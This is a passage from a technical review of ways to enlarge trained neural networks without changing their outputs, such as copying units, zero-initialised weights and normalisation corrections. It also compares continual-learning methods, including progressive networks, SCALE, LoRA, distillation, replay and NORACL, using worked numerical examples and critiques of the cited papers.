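Copying and zero weights are special cases of a general rule. Let A and B be matrices with a row for each unit in the enlarged layer and a column for each unit in the original. The rule replaces the layer's weights W with AW, and the next layer's weights W′ with W′Bᵀ. At one hidden layer, this is the transfer that Hahn and Raghavan use, with A coming from the matrix leading into the layer and B from the matrix leading out of it.

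Let z = Wh be the weighted sums that the old units computed. The next layer used to receive W′s(z), and now receives W′Bᵀs(Az). The two are equal for every input if

$$B^{T} s(Az) = s(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Now suppose that each row of A copies one old unit, so that it contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Applying s after copying then gives the same result as copying after applying s, so s(Az) = A s(z). The condition becomes

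$$B^{T}A = I$$

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the shares of the outgoing weights must add up to 1 across all the copies of a unit, and no copy may take over the outgoing weights of a different unit. Halving is one solution, and shares of 0.7 and 0.3 would do as well.

Copying the first unit of the absolute-value network gives A the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and B the rows (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), so BᵀA = I. If an added unit has zero outgoing weights, its row of B is all zeros and its row of A can contain anything.

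When rows mix several units, BᵀA = I does not guarantee that the enlarged network computes the same function. Let A have the rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B the rows (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). Then BᵀA = I, and a network without activation functions would be unaffected. But the absolute-value network's new input weights are 0, −1 and 0, and its new output weights are 1, 0 and 0, so it returns zero for every input, with an error of 2.50.

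Random matrices fail the condition almost without exception. The random A and B that raised the error of the absolute-value network to 1.99 in the earlier example have the product

$$B^{T}A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.18 & -0.04 \\ -0.06 & 0.06 \end{bmatrix}$$

which is nowhere near the identity, so a transfer that starts there depends on the training of A and B that follows.

The condition also shows why growing a layer is easier than shrinking it. If the new layer is narrower than the old one, BᵀA has too low a rank to equal the identity, so an exact transfer exists only if some of the old units were redundant.

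### New weights that cannot learn

Even if an enlarged network gives the right outputs at the start, its new weights may not let it compute anything more. The copies in the absolute-value network both have an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 0.5. They have the same activity, and therefore the same gradients, on every training example, so they remain identical throughout training and the three hidden units can compute only what two could.

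Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to every copy except the first, which changes the outputs slightly. For example, if the copy's input weight were 1.05 instead of 1, the network would return 1.025x for positive inputs, an error of about 0.0008. They consider the noise unnecessary when training uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step and so treats the copies differently.

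Splitting the outgoing weights unequally between the copies would also leave the outputs unchanged, and the copies would then diverge in training because the gradient on a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. The effect would be weaker under Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient and would make the first update to the incoming weights the same for both copies.

Another solution is to freeze the original units while the copies train. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) double the width of the feed-forward parts of Gemma3-1B, a Google language model with about a billion parameters, and halve the outgoing weights. By default they then train only the added weights, so the copies start to differ from the originals at the first training step.

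A different scheme, used for mathematics problems, trains all the incoming weights, old and new, and freezes all the outgoing ones. The two copies of a unit appear to stay identical under this scheme, because they start with the same incoming weights, have the same frozen outgoing weights, and therefore get the same gradient at every step. Unless the code adds noise or dropout that the description leaves out, the enlarged network can compute only what the original could with its own incoming weights retrained. This scheme did better on the mathematics problems than the default one. If the copies did stay identical, the improvement came from retraining the original weights rather than from the added units.

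Starting from zeros causes a different problem, because it can delay or prevent learning. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights start to learn one step late, and so do the weights behind a zero gate. A ReLU unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero never learns. This happens in the version of Hahn and Raghavan's transfer that starts from identity matrices.

This may explain a result that Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LOIRE*, where they enlarge language models in stages as new sources of text arrive. They compared their growth rules with filling all the added weights with random values and with filling them all with zeros. Both alternatives gave worse perplexity right after growth, which they take as evidence that their rules preserve the function better. But filling the weights with zeros preserves the function too, so it more likely did worse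 because units added in earlier stages had never learned anything.

The incoming weights of new units are free, so engineers can choose them to help with the next task. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, tested several choices on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, which they widened and then trained on Korean text. They divide each enlarged weight matrix into four blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & W_{12} \\ W_{21} & W_{22} \end{bmatrix}$$

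W holds the old weights. The block $W_{12}$, which carries signals from new units to old ones, is set to zero, so the old units receive exactly what they did before. The new units also feed the final scores over the vocabulary, so the weights connecting them to those scores must start at zero too for the outputs to stay identical. The other two blocks can start at any values. The model learned Korean best when $W_{21}$, which carries signals from old units to new ones, started as a compressed version of W and $W_{22}$ started at zero. The pairs of starting values that included random ones did worst. The trained weights already pick out useful patterns, and the new units apparently benefit from starting with them.

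### Normalisation, attention heads and optimiser state

Some parts of a modern network combine the values of many units, so adding units changes what the old ones produce even if every new weight is zero. For example, many language models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of its mean square. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). With two zeros added, the mean is taken over four entries, so the root mean square falls to 2.5 and the vector becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The old entries have grown by a factor of √2. The layer multiplies its result by trained scaling parameters, so Gesmundo and Maile correct for the growth by dividing those parameters by √2, or in general by the square root of the ratio of the new length to the old.

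Layer normalisation has no such repair because it also subtracts the average. It turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), but (3, 4, 0, 0) into (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98). The shift in the old entries depends on their average, which varies between inputs. The new entries also become nonzero, so any random weights applied to them change the output.

Lengthening the keys in an attention head also requires a correction, because the head divides its attention scores by the square root of the key length. Going from 64 entries to 128 raises the divisor from 8 to 11.3. Gesmundo and Maile therefore set the new key weights to zero and multiply the old ones by √2 to keep the scores the same.

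Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts each training batch's average and divides by its standard deviation. A copied unit needs a copy of the matching scale parameter, and an inserted identity layer needs a scale and an offset that undo the normalisation. Chen and colleagues estimate these by running training data through the network. The layer then returns its input exactly when it uses stored averages, as at test time, but only approximately during training, because each batch has slightly different statistics.

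In practice, enlarging a network can change its outputs more than it should in theory. Han, Wang and colleagues grew a BERT-type language model, which learns to fill in missing words, and measured its perplexity before and after each growth step.

| What they enlarged | Perplexity before | Perplexity right after |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | 6.72 | 7.48 |
| Feed-forward parts | 5.68 | 5.90 |
| Number of attention heads | 4.98 | 5.18 |
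| Number of layers | 4.70 | 4.79 |

They proved that all four rules preserve the function, but they did not explain the deviations. Normalisation could be the cause of the largest one. They describe their network as using layer normalisation, but they took their rule for the hidden vector from Gesmundo and Maile, who derived it for RMS normalisation.

In the table of model sizes, doubling the number of heads left the model at 71.69 million parameters, although six new heads of the same size per layer would have added about 14 million. The code may have divided the existing weights among more heads, which changes the attention scores and does not preserve the function. None of this explains the rise of 0.22 for the feed-forward parts, where the rule is exact under either kind of normalisation, so part of the difference may come from how they measured it.

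The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, can also do damage just after the network grows. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and scales each step by the first divided by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero, and Adam uses a count of past steps to correct for the missing history. If new weights start with empty averages but share a count that is already many thousands, the correction has almost no effect. With the usual settings and a constant gradient, the first step on a new weight is then 3.2 times the learning rate, and the step size grows to about 6.6 times the learning rate by the twelfth step.

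Clearing all the averages and restarting the step count fixes this for the new weights, but then the first step moves every old weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Keeping the old weights' averages and giving the new weights their own step count is safer. Chen and colleagues also advise starting the enlarged network at about a tenth of the original's initial learning rate, because it continues an earlier training run.

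### Growth that starts from an approximate copy

Some popular methods change the function a network computes and rely on further training to recover. Stacking, for example, makes a Transformer deeper by repeating its trained layers. Suppose a layer adds half of its input to its input, turning x into 1.5x. A stacked copy would turn that into 2.25x, while a copy behind a zero gate would leave it at 1.5x. SOLAR, a language model from 2023, was deepened this way and then pretrained further to recover its performance.

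LOIRE's rule for adding layers lies between stacking and the zero gate. It inserts a copy of a layer straight after the original and mixes the copy's output with its input:

$$H_{\text{new}} = \lambda H + (1-\lambda)\,F(H)$$

Here H is the output of the original layer and F is the copy. At first λ is 1, so the copy has no effect and the network computes the same function as before. During training λ falls to 0, which leaves an ordinary Transformer with the copy stacked on the original layer. This changes the network's output unless training adjusts the weights to compensate. In the example above, the output would drift from 1.5x to 2.25x if the weights stayed fixed.

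LiGO (Wang et al., 2023) learns a linear map from the weights of a small Transformer to those of a larger one. Lok does not count LiGO or stacking as function-preserving, because neither makes the larger network start out computing exactly what the small one does. How close LiGO gets depends on the training data and on how well the map is trained. Hahn and Raghavan's formula V = AWBᵀ is also a trained linear map from old weights to new ones, so their method belongs in the same group as LiGO when A and B start from random values.

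When pretraining on a fixed body of text, an enlarged network that only approximately matches the original at first just needs extra training time, because it keeps training on the same text and can relearn what it lost. An approximate match is riskier in continual learning, where the data needed to relearn an old skill may no longer be available.

### The claim that transfer was impossible

Chen and colleagues showed how to widen a layer without changing what the network computes. A 3 × 3 filter also becomes an equivalent 5 × 5 filter with a border of zeros, provided that the padding around the image grows to match. Ten years after Chen and colleagues' result, Hahn and Raghavan write that moving information between weight spaces of different shapes is "currently impossible", and that engineers who make a general change to an architecture must start the new network from random weights. This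 is wrong for the changes to layer widths and filter sizes that their own search makes.

The idea was not new to continual learning either. Chen and colleagues suggested using their methods in lifelong learning systems, where a small network may suit the early data and a larger one the later data. *ELLE* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) expanded the width and depth of language models in this way as new text arrived, and LOIRE enlarged four dimensions. Hahn and Raghavan's review of related work covers several methods for growing networks during continual learning but does not mention Net2Net, network morphism or LiGO.

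Exact transfer still works when the new network contains the old one in some form. No general method achieves it when a layer shrinks, which one version of their search allows, or when the new architecture is unrelated to the old one. Chen and colleagues also tried a more general approach, training the hidden layers of a large, randomly initialized network to predict those of the small one. This gave no worthwhile speedup, and they left fully general transfer as an open problem.

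The omission also matters for the experiments. A network widened with copied units or zero outgoing weights would have been the natural comparison for the transferred network, because it needs no training of A and B and its boundary jump is zero.

### Speed and accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on ImageNet with Inception, an image network. They first trained a version with about 30% of the usual number of weights in most layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network came close to its final accuracy after about 3 million batches, about 2 million fewer than a network of the same size that started from random weights. It also learned faster than a network whose added units had random weights. Its final accuracy was the same as for training from scratch. The 2 million batches saved do not include the training of the small network, so the full saving applies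 only if the engineer already has one.

They then enlarged Inception networks beyond the standard size, widening one by a factor of √2 and adding eight layers to each module of another. The best result was 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, a record at the time. They did not train the larger networks from scratch, so the result shows that growing a network is a practical way to get a good large one, but not that it works better than training from scratch.

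Growth has since been used mainly for language models, because their pretraining is so expensive. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) found that it is better to enlarge the hidden vector early and add heads and layers late, and LOIRE's schedule is based on this finding. Han, Wang and colleagues tried a partly reversed order that began with the layers and ended with the hidden vector. The final average perplexity over five sources of text was 22.23, compared with 19.19 for the original order.

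In that experiment LOIRE grew a model from 28 million to 105 million parameters in four steps. The main comparison was a model that had 105 million parameters from the start and also retrained on stored text. LOIRE used 29% less computation on average and ended with a slightly better perplexity, 19.19 against 20.66. Most of the saving came early. The first stage used only 19% as much computation as the same stage for the full-size model, and the next three used between 71% and 77%. The table has no figure for the fifth stage. If the average covers all five, the fifth must have used about 10% more computation than the full-size model, so the saving would shrink as training at full size continued.

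LOIRE trained a BERT-type model in under 29 hours, compared with over 48 for LiGO. It also scored higher on most language tests, but Han, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce LiGO's scores and took them from the LiGO paper, so the quality comparison is less reliable than the time comparison.

Adila and colleagues adapt a trained model by growing it. They increase the number of weights in Gemma3-1B by about 60% and train only the new ones. This matched ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on translation, science questions, and judging whether one scientific statement follows from another. They also tried widening only the nine or ten layers whose weights changed most in an initial run of ordinary fine-tuning. This matched the full expansion, and the trained weights numbered only about 30% of the original total. The initial run takes extra compute, so the saving is smaller than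 the number of trained weights suggests.

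## Keeping old knowledge while the enlarged network learns

Function-preserving growth guarantees unchanged outputs only until the next training step. Once the new weights start to change, they can alter the network's outputs on old tasks even if every old weight stays frozen.

An enlarged network can forget an old task even when its old weights are frozen. Suppose the absolute-value network gains a third hidden unit with an input weight of 0.5 and an output weight of zero, so that the boundary jump is zero. The four old weights are frozen, and the new unit trains on a task B with one example, the input 3 with correct output 6. The old units contribute 3, so training stops when the new unit contributes the other 3. The new unit responds to every positive input, so the network now returns 2x for all of them, and its error on task A rises from 0 to 1.25. Lok's enlarged Transformer, whose original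 layers were also frozen, got much worse on Wikipedia text for the same reason.

Moon and Cho (2025), in *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, point out the same problem in networks that store knowledge in memory slots. Such a network compares its input with every slot and returns a weighted average of their contents, with weights that sum to 1. If two frozen slots have match scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a new slot with a score of 1 reduces these to 0.42 and 0.16. Moon and Cho add a penalty that pushes new slots to be perpendicular to frozen ones, which lowers the new slots' scores on old inputs. But a new slot with a score of 0 would still reduce the first slot's weight to 0.58.

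Some of the methods below protect the old weights and the paths between them, some protect the outputs, and some rely on stored data.

### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give every task its own network, called a column. When a new task arrives, they freeze the existing columns and start another from random weights. The new column can read the old ones through sideways connections. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

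$$h_{k,i} = s\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

where $h$ is a layer's activity, $W$ holds the column's own weights and $U$ the sideways weights. Signals run only from older columns to newer ones, so no weight of a later column appears in the formula for an earlier one. The old outputs therefore stay exactly the same on every input, however long training continues. The new parts start from random weights and still erase nothing, because they never feed an old output.

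At test time, the network needs to be told which task each input belongs to so that it uses the right column. The network also grows quickly. Between two layers of $n$ units each, column $k$ needs $n^2$ weights of its own and $(k-1)n^2$ sideways weights. Ten columns need $55n^2$, compared with $10n^2$ for ten unconnected networks. Rusu and colleagues also tried sending the sideways signals through a small extra layer, which they expected to keep the number of sideways weights close to the size of the first column. For fully connected layers it doesn't, because the extra layer still needs a weight from every unit in every earlier column. They found that later columns relied on a shrinking share of their features, so smaller columns might be enough.

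The sideways connections are meant to speed up learning, and Rusu and colleagues tested this with game-playing agents. The table gives the area under the learning curve on a new game, as a percentage of the area for a network trained on that game alone. Each cell shows the mean over games, with the median in brackets.

| Agent | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on another game, then all layers fine-tuned | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
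| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| New column beside a frozen trained column | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

The comparison with a random column shows that the new column uses the old features. Progressive networks show a clear gain over ordinary fine-tuning on Pong, but none on the Atari games with two columns. On the mazes, the gain comes mostly from a few levels, since the median barely changes. The stronger reason to use progressive networks is that the first game's column still works after the network learns a new game.

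### Growing only where the new task needs it

Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, keep a single network and let each task change part of it. They train the first task with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, so each unit has few connections. For each later task the method works as follows:

1. It fits a sparse output unit for the new task on the existing top layer, traces every unit with a path to that output, and retrains only the weights among those units.
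2. If the loss is still above a threshold, it adds a fixed number of units to every layer. A further penalty pushes all the incoming weights of unneeded units to zero together, and the method then removes those units.
3. It measures how far each old unit's incoming weights have moved during the task. If the distance exceeds a second threshold, it splits the unit into two copies, so that old and new tasks can each have a suitable version, and trains again briefly.
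4. It labels every added unit with the number of the current task. When the network later answers a question from an old task, it ignores units with higher numbers.

The labels solve the problem in the opening example, because task A would never use the third unit, but the network must be told which task it is performing. The retrained old weights are protected only approximately. Step 3 compares each unit with its position one task earlier, so a unit that moves 0.9 of the threshold in the same direction during each of ten tasks ends up nine thresholds from its starting point without ever being split.

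Yoon and colleagues tested the method on rotated and noisy digits, on CIFAR-100 and on 50 kinds of animal. It performed about as well as training a separate network for each task, while using 18.0%, 60.3% and 11.9% as many parameters on the three datasets. On the digits, performance on early tasks did not noticeably decline as the network learned later ones, though it declined slightly without the labels. Progressive networks did worse on all three datasets, most of all on the animals, where growing by a fixed amount for each of 50 tasks was probably a poor fit.

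### Blocking the path from new features to old ones

Lee and colleagues want a widened language model that needs no task label. In their enlarged layer, with old features x and new features u, the old units compute

$$s(Wx + W_{12}u)$$

and the new units compute $s(W_{21}x + W_{22}u)$. If $W_{12}$ is zero, the old units' activity is $s(Wx)$, whatever the values of u, $W_{21}$ and $W_{22}$. Function-preserving growth needs this only at the start. Lee and colleagues also freeze W and $W_{12}$, so it remains true after any number of training steps. If every layer follows the same rule, each layer receives the same old features as before and passes on the same old features, so the result extends to the whole depth of the network.

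The proof covers a simplified network with residual connections but no attention, feed-forward parts or normalisation. The result might not hold with normalisation, because a change in the new features can rescale the old ones.

The proof also does not cover the model's answers. Each vocabulary score is the sum of a part from the old features and a part from the new ones, so the new features can change an old answer, as the third unit did in the opening example.

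The table shows average accuracy on five English tests and three Korean ones, before and after Llama-3.2-1B trained on Korean text.

| Training | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 51.2% |
| All weights | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| Low-rank adapters | 42.6% | 57.3% |
| New layers between frozen old ones (LLaMA Pro) | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| SCALE, $W_{12}$ frozen at zero | 46.1% | 53.1% |
| SCALE, $W_{12}$ trainable in upper layers | 46.2% | 55.1% |
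| SCALE with routing | 46.5% | 55.5% |

The model with $W_{12}$ frozen at zero still lost one point in English, which fits the gap in the proof. It gained only two points in Korean, compared with six when all the weights were trained, because its old features cannot use anything new. The English scores of the three SCALE versions are too close to rank.

The routing version computes two sets of scores for each token: preserved scores, which leave out the effect of $W_{12}$, and adapted scores, which include it. It mostly uses the preserved scores when the two sets are similar, and it uses the adapted scores when they differ. As a result, when training has badly changed the answer to an old question, the two sets disagree and the router uses the changed answer.

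Lee and colleagues also tested routing on a small model that learned facts about one group of invented people and then about another. Accuracy on the first group fell to about 15% within 200 steps, both when they trained all the weights and when they used LLaMA Pro. Routing delayed and reduced the forgetting, keeping accuracy at 100% for 4,000 steps, but accuracy still ended at 36.9%.

### Copied units in a frozen model

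Adila and colleagues let the new units send their output to the old ones. In their enlarged Gemma3-1B, only the copied units, with their halved outgoing weights, are trained by default. To check whether the model keeps its original abilities, they use WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence.

Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or on scientific entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another) cut the WinoGrande score to near zero, while the enlarged model kept almost all of its original score. When Adila and colleagues varied the number of enlarged layers, the score stayed within about 2% of its original value under the default scheme. Results were similar on a model four times as large.

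Guessing between two words would score about 50%, so a fall to near zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped answering in the expected format. Some of the apparent forgetting may have been a loss of that format rather than of common sense.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activity using function vectors. To build one, they find the ten attention heads that matter most when the model works out a task from examples in its prompt, and add up those heads' average outputs. They then compare the vector with the original model's using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. After training on entailment, the similarity was 0.95 for the enlarged model and 0.28 for the fine-tuned one. After training on translation, the gap was smaller, at 0.76 against 0.58. Even in the enlarged model, only five of the original ten heads were still among the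 most important.

These are measurements, and the method has no guarantee behind them. Suppose training changes a copy's incoming weights by Δw and its outgoing weights by Δv. For an input h that activates the unit, the layer's output changes by approximately

$$\Delta v \, s(w\cdot h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,(\Delta w\cdot h)$$

All inputs, including those from old tasks, pass through the copies, and the training loss has no term that keeps this change small for old inputs. A single test of common sense also does not measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

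In another experiment, they froze the original model and added new layers that started from zero. The WinoGrande score dropped sharply as they added more layers, which shows that freezing alone does not preserve old knowledge. They conclude that copying the trained weights is what matters. But this experiment also put the new weights in extra layers instead of wider ones, so it cannot separate the effect of copying the weights from the effect of where the new weights go.

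Deleting the copies and doubling the frozen outgoing weights recovers the original model exactly. This doesn't work for the scheme used on mathematics problems, because it retrains the old incoming weights. Under that scheme, the WinoGrande score gradually declined as more layers grew.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2022, leaves a trained weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

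$$W + PQ$$

If W is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and the rank is 16, P is 2,048 × 16 and Q is 16 × 2,048. Together they have 65,536 entries, 1.6% as many as W. P starts at zero, so adding the adapter does not change the network's outputs. W + PQ has the same shape as W, so although the adapter adds trainable numbers, a retrained W could compute anything the network computes with it.

Keeping W fixed doesn't protect the old skill while the adapter is active. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with rank-256 adapters lost as much of its English as one with every weight trained. Sharing one adapter across a sequence of tasks can also cause ordinary interference, since each task overwrites the adapter's entries.

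An engineer can instead keep a separate adapter for each task and switch between them. Each old task then keeps the weights it had after its own training. The adapters take little extra memory, but the system must know which one to use. *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026) builds on this arrangement by permanently freezing a shared lower network and distilling the upper layers of a larger teacher into a compact expert, such as an adapter.

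### Matching the old outputs

Distillation does not need the new network to contain the old weights, because it compares only outputs. Let $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the two networks' probabilities for the old classes. While the new network trains on task B, the method minimises

$$L_B(\theta') + \lambda\sum_x \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of $p_{\text{old}}\ln(p_{\text{old}}/p_{\text{new}})$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Implementations usually divide the logits by a temperature first, which gives unlikely classes more influence. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses a temperature of 2.

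Distillation uses the old weights only to compute $p_{\text{old}}$, so the new network can have any shape. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) trains one student on a series of teachers and tries several sizes of each. Distillation also works when the new network is smaller, where exact weight transfer is usually impossible. In *Low-Complexity Inference in Continual Learning via Compressed Knowledge Transfer* (2025), a large teacher learns each task and a compact student learns from it. The student handles each new task before the teacher does, so that the teacher still has its knowledge of the previous task.

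Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) uses no data from old tasks. Before training on a new task, the method records the old network's responses to the new task's images, then uses them as targets for the old outputs during training. Li and Hoiem also train the new output layer alone for a while before training the other layers. With plain fine-tuning, this step greatly improved performance on old tasks, which is direct evidence that fitting the output layer first reduces forgetting. It improved their own method only slightly.

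Training the new network to match the old one's responses to new inputs constrains it only on those inputs. Suppose an engineer redesigns the absolute-value network and distils the old version into the new one using only positive inputs. The new network learns to return x for positive inputs but can return anything for negative ones. If the engineer also included negative inputs, it could learn the whole function without labels.

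Distillation is also harder after a redraw, because the network's outputs already differ from its earlier outputs at the first step. The loss has to rebuild a skill, whereas in an unchanged network, whose outputs match at first, it only has to maintain one.

A network can also keep the same relative probabilities for the old classes and still misclassify old images. Suppose an image of an old class has logits of 2 and 0 for two old classes and 1 for a new class. If training lowers both old logits by 2, they become 0 and −2. The probabilities computed over the old classes alone don't change, so the distillation loss is zero, but the new class now has the highest score. Bakshi, Pattanaik and Srinivasan (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, measured this effect after training a network on the two halves of CIFAR-100 with *Learning without Forgetting*. The network classified 74.2% of images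 from the first half correctly when it knew which half each image came from, but only 7.5% when it had to choose among all 100 classes.

The teacher can be a recent copy of the model or the original. In the main experiment of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learns 20 facts in sequence, and the teacher for each fact is the model as it was just before learning it. A separate experiment always uses the original model as the teacher. A recent teacher passes on the facts learned so far, along with any errors, while the original has neither the new facts nor those errors.

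Distillation combines well with freezing because it constrains the new weights, which freezing leaves free to change. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds a branch of about a million weights to a frozen language model of 35 million. It trains only the branch, with an extra KL loss that penalises departures from the old model's predictions. This requires extra computation to produce the old model's predictions and to pass gradients back through the frozen layers.

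### Replay across a change of shape

Stored examples consist of inputs and correct answers, so they work with any architecture. If the weights are reinitialized, though, the network has to relearn the old task from replay, and a set of examples large enough to maintain a skill may be too small to relearn it.

Stored images take less memory than the network's weights. Twenty uncompressed images for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 take about 6 megabytes, while 11.2 million weights take about 45 at four bytes each. But storing that many images was not enough even for a network that kept its shape and weights between tasks. When Bakshi and colleagues split the classes into ten tasks, plain replay with 20 images per class ended with an average accuracy of 16.2%.

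### Penalties on weight changes, and NORACL

Elastic weight consolidation penalises each weight for moving away from its old value. This makes sense only if weight $k$ does the same job in the new network as in the old one, which is no longer true after random re-initialisation.

The absolute-value network shows this even without a redraw. With a squared-error loss, each of its four weights has an importance of 1.25 on task A. Swapping the two hidden units changes the input weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, and the network still returns |x|. With λ = 1, the penalty for the swap is (1.25 / 2) × (2² + 2²) = 5, although the loss on task A has not changed.

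If the engineer redraws the weights but keeps the old values as the reference point, the penalty would pull the weights back towards the values just discarded, which defeats the purpose of the redraw. Using the new random values as the reference point would protect a network that cannot do the old task. In a wider layer, the added weights have no old values to refer to. A transfer of the form $AWB^{T}$ causes the same difficulty, since each new weight mixes many old ones and so has no single old value to refer to.

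Function-preserving growth keeps the link between old and new weights, so the penalty can carry over. If an engineer splits a unit into two copies and halves the value of each outgoing weight, the halved values become the new reference points. The importance of each copy's outgoing weights stays the same. The importance of its incoming weights falls to a quarter, because the output is half as sensitive to them and importance depends on the square of that sensitivity.

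*NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) combines the penalty with growth. The network adds units to a layer when two conditions are met. The share of independent patterns in the layer's activity must be close to or above its level at the end of the previous task, and the importance of the layer's weights for the current data must be high compared with the past. New units start with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Their importance is also zero, so they can learn freely.

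Giving the new weights zero importance also leaves old tasks unprotected while the new units learn. In the opening example, the penalty would stay at zero while the error on task A rose to 1.25. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the weights learned on earlier tasks stay exactly fixed, but only for a simplified sequence in which each task is to memorise one random pattern. Even if the old weights stay fixed, the network's outputs on old tasks can change.

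They tested the method without task labels, on small networks. On ten tasks of digits with shuffled pixels, a network that grew to 49,200 weights averaged 79.4% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a fixed network of 54,900 weights with the same penalty. On rotated digits, the two networks did equally well. The growing network also added units where the tasks needed them. With shuffled pixels, its first hidden layer grew from about 32 to 60 units, while the second hardly grew.

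They also tested a fixed network that had the final width from the start, a control that Hahn and Raghavan left out. Over 50 tasks of shuffled digits, the growing network overtook the fixed one within ten tasks and finished ahead, but scored only about 48%. On five tasks from CIFAR-10, with image features from a frozen network, the growing network scored 86.3% and the fixed one 85.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. So growing at the right time can help more than extra width alone, but the evidence comes from very small networks.

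### Knowledge Fusion Network

Bakshi and colleagues' method, the Knowledge Fusion Network, resembles progressive networks but doesn't need a task label. For each new task, it trains a small separate network of 2.8 million weights, called a specialist, from a random start. A fusion stage then merges the specialist's features with the old ones. This stage adds channels if the share of the new features that lies outside the span of the old ones exceeds a threshold. Every task in their experiments exceeded it, so the test never affected the result.

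The old specialists stay frozen, but the output layer and the parts that combine the specialists' features keep training, using 20 stored images per class and a distillation loss. The method can still forget through these shared parts. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, its average accuracy at the end was 22.3%, compared with 16.2% for replay, and it forgot 57.9 points, compared with 73.4. These figures come from a single run. On two tasks from CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the first five classes fell from 75.8% to 10.0%, even though the old specialists' weights were frozen.

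The fused network ended with 28.1 million weights, compared with 11.2 million for the replay network. At four bytes each, the extra weights take up as much space as about 22,000 uncompressed CIFAR images, or 44% of the training set. Replay with a store of that size would have been a fairer comparison.

### How the methods compare

The table applies when the old skill is intact at the start of training on the new task. Distillation and replay are exceptions because they can also rebuild a lost skill. "Task label" means that the system must know at test time which task an input belongs to.

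| Method | Extra memory | Task label | Old data | Protection of old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | A column per task, plus sideways weights that grow with the square of the number of tasks | Yes | None | Outputs exactly unchanged |
| Dynamically expandable networks | Only the units that each task needs | Yes | None | Added units have no effect; retrained old weights can drift |
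| SCALE, $W_{12}$ frozen at zero | Wider layers | No | None | Old features fixed in a simplified network; final scores can change |
| Copied units (Adila and colleagues) | 30–60% more weights | No | None | Measured only |
| One low-rank adapter per task | Often a few per cent per task | Yes | None | Outputs exactly unchanged |
| One shared low-rank adapter | The same, once | No | None | None |
| Distillation | The old network or its recorded outputs, during training | No, but results can be very poor without one | None, though old inputs help | Old outputs encouraged on the training inputs only |
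| Replay | Stored examples | No | Yes | Depends on the size of the store |
| NORACL | Added units, plus an importance and a reference value per weight | No | None | Penalty on old weights; none against new units |
| Knowledge Fusion Network | 2.8 million weights per task, plus stored examples | No | 20 images per class | Old specialists fixed; shared parts can forget |

Both methods that keep old outputs exactly unchanged need a task label. If task A requires an output of 1 for the input 1 and task B requires 2, no network with a single output can satisfy both without a task label. When the two tasks' inputs differ, a network can learn to identify the task from the input, but the weights it uses to do so can change when it trains on later tasks.
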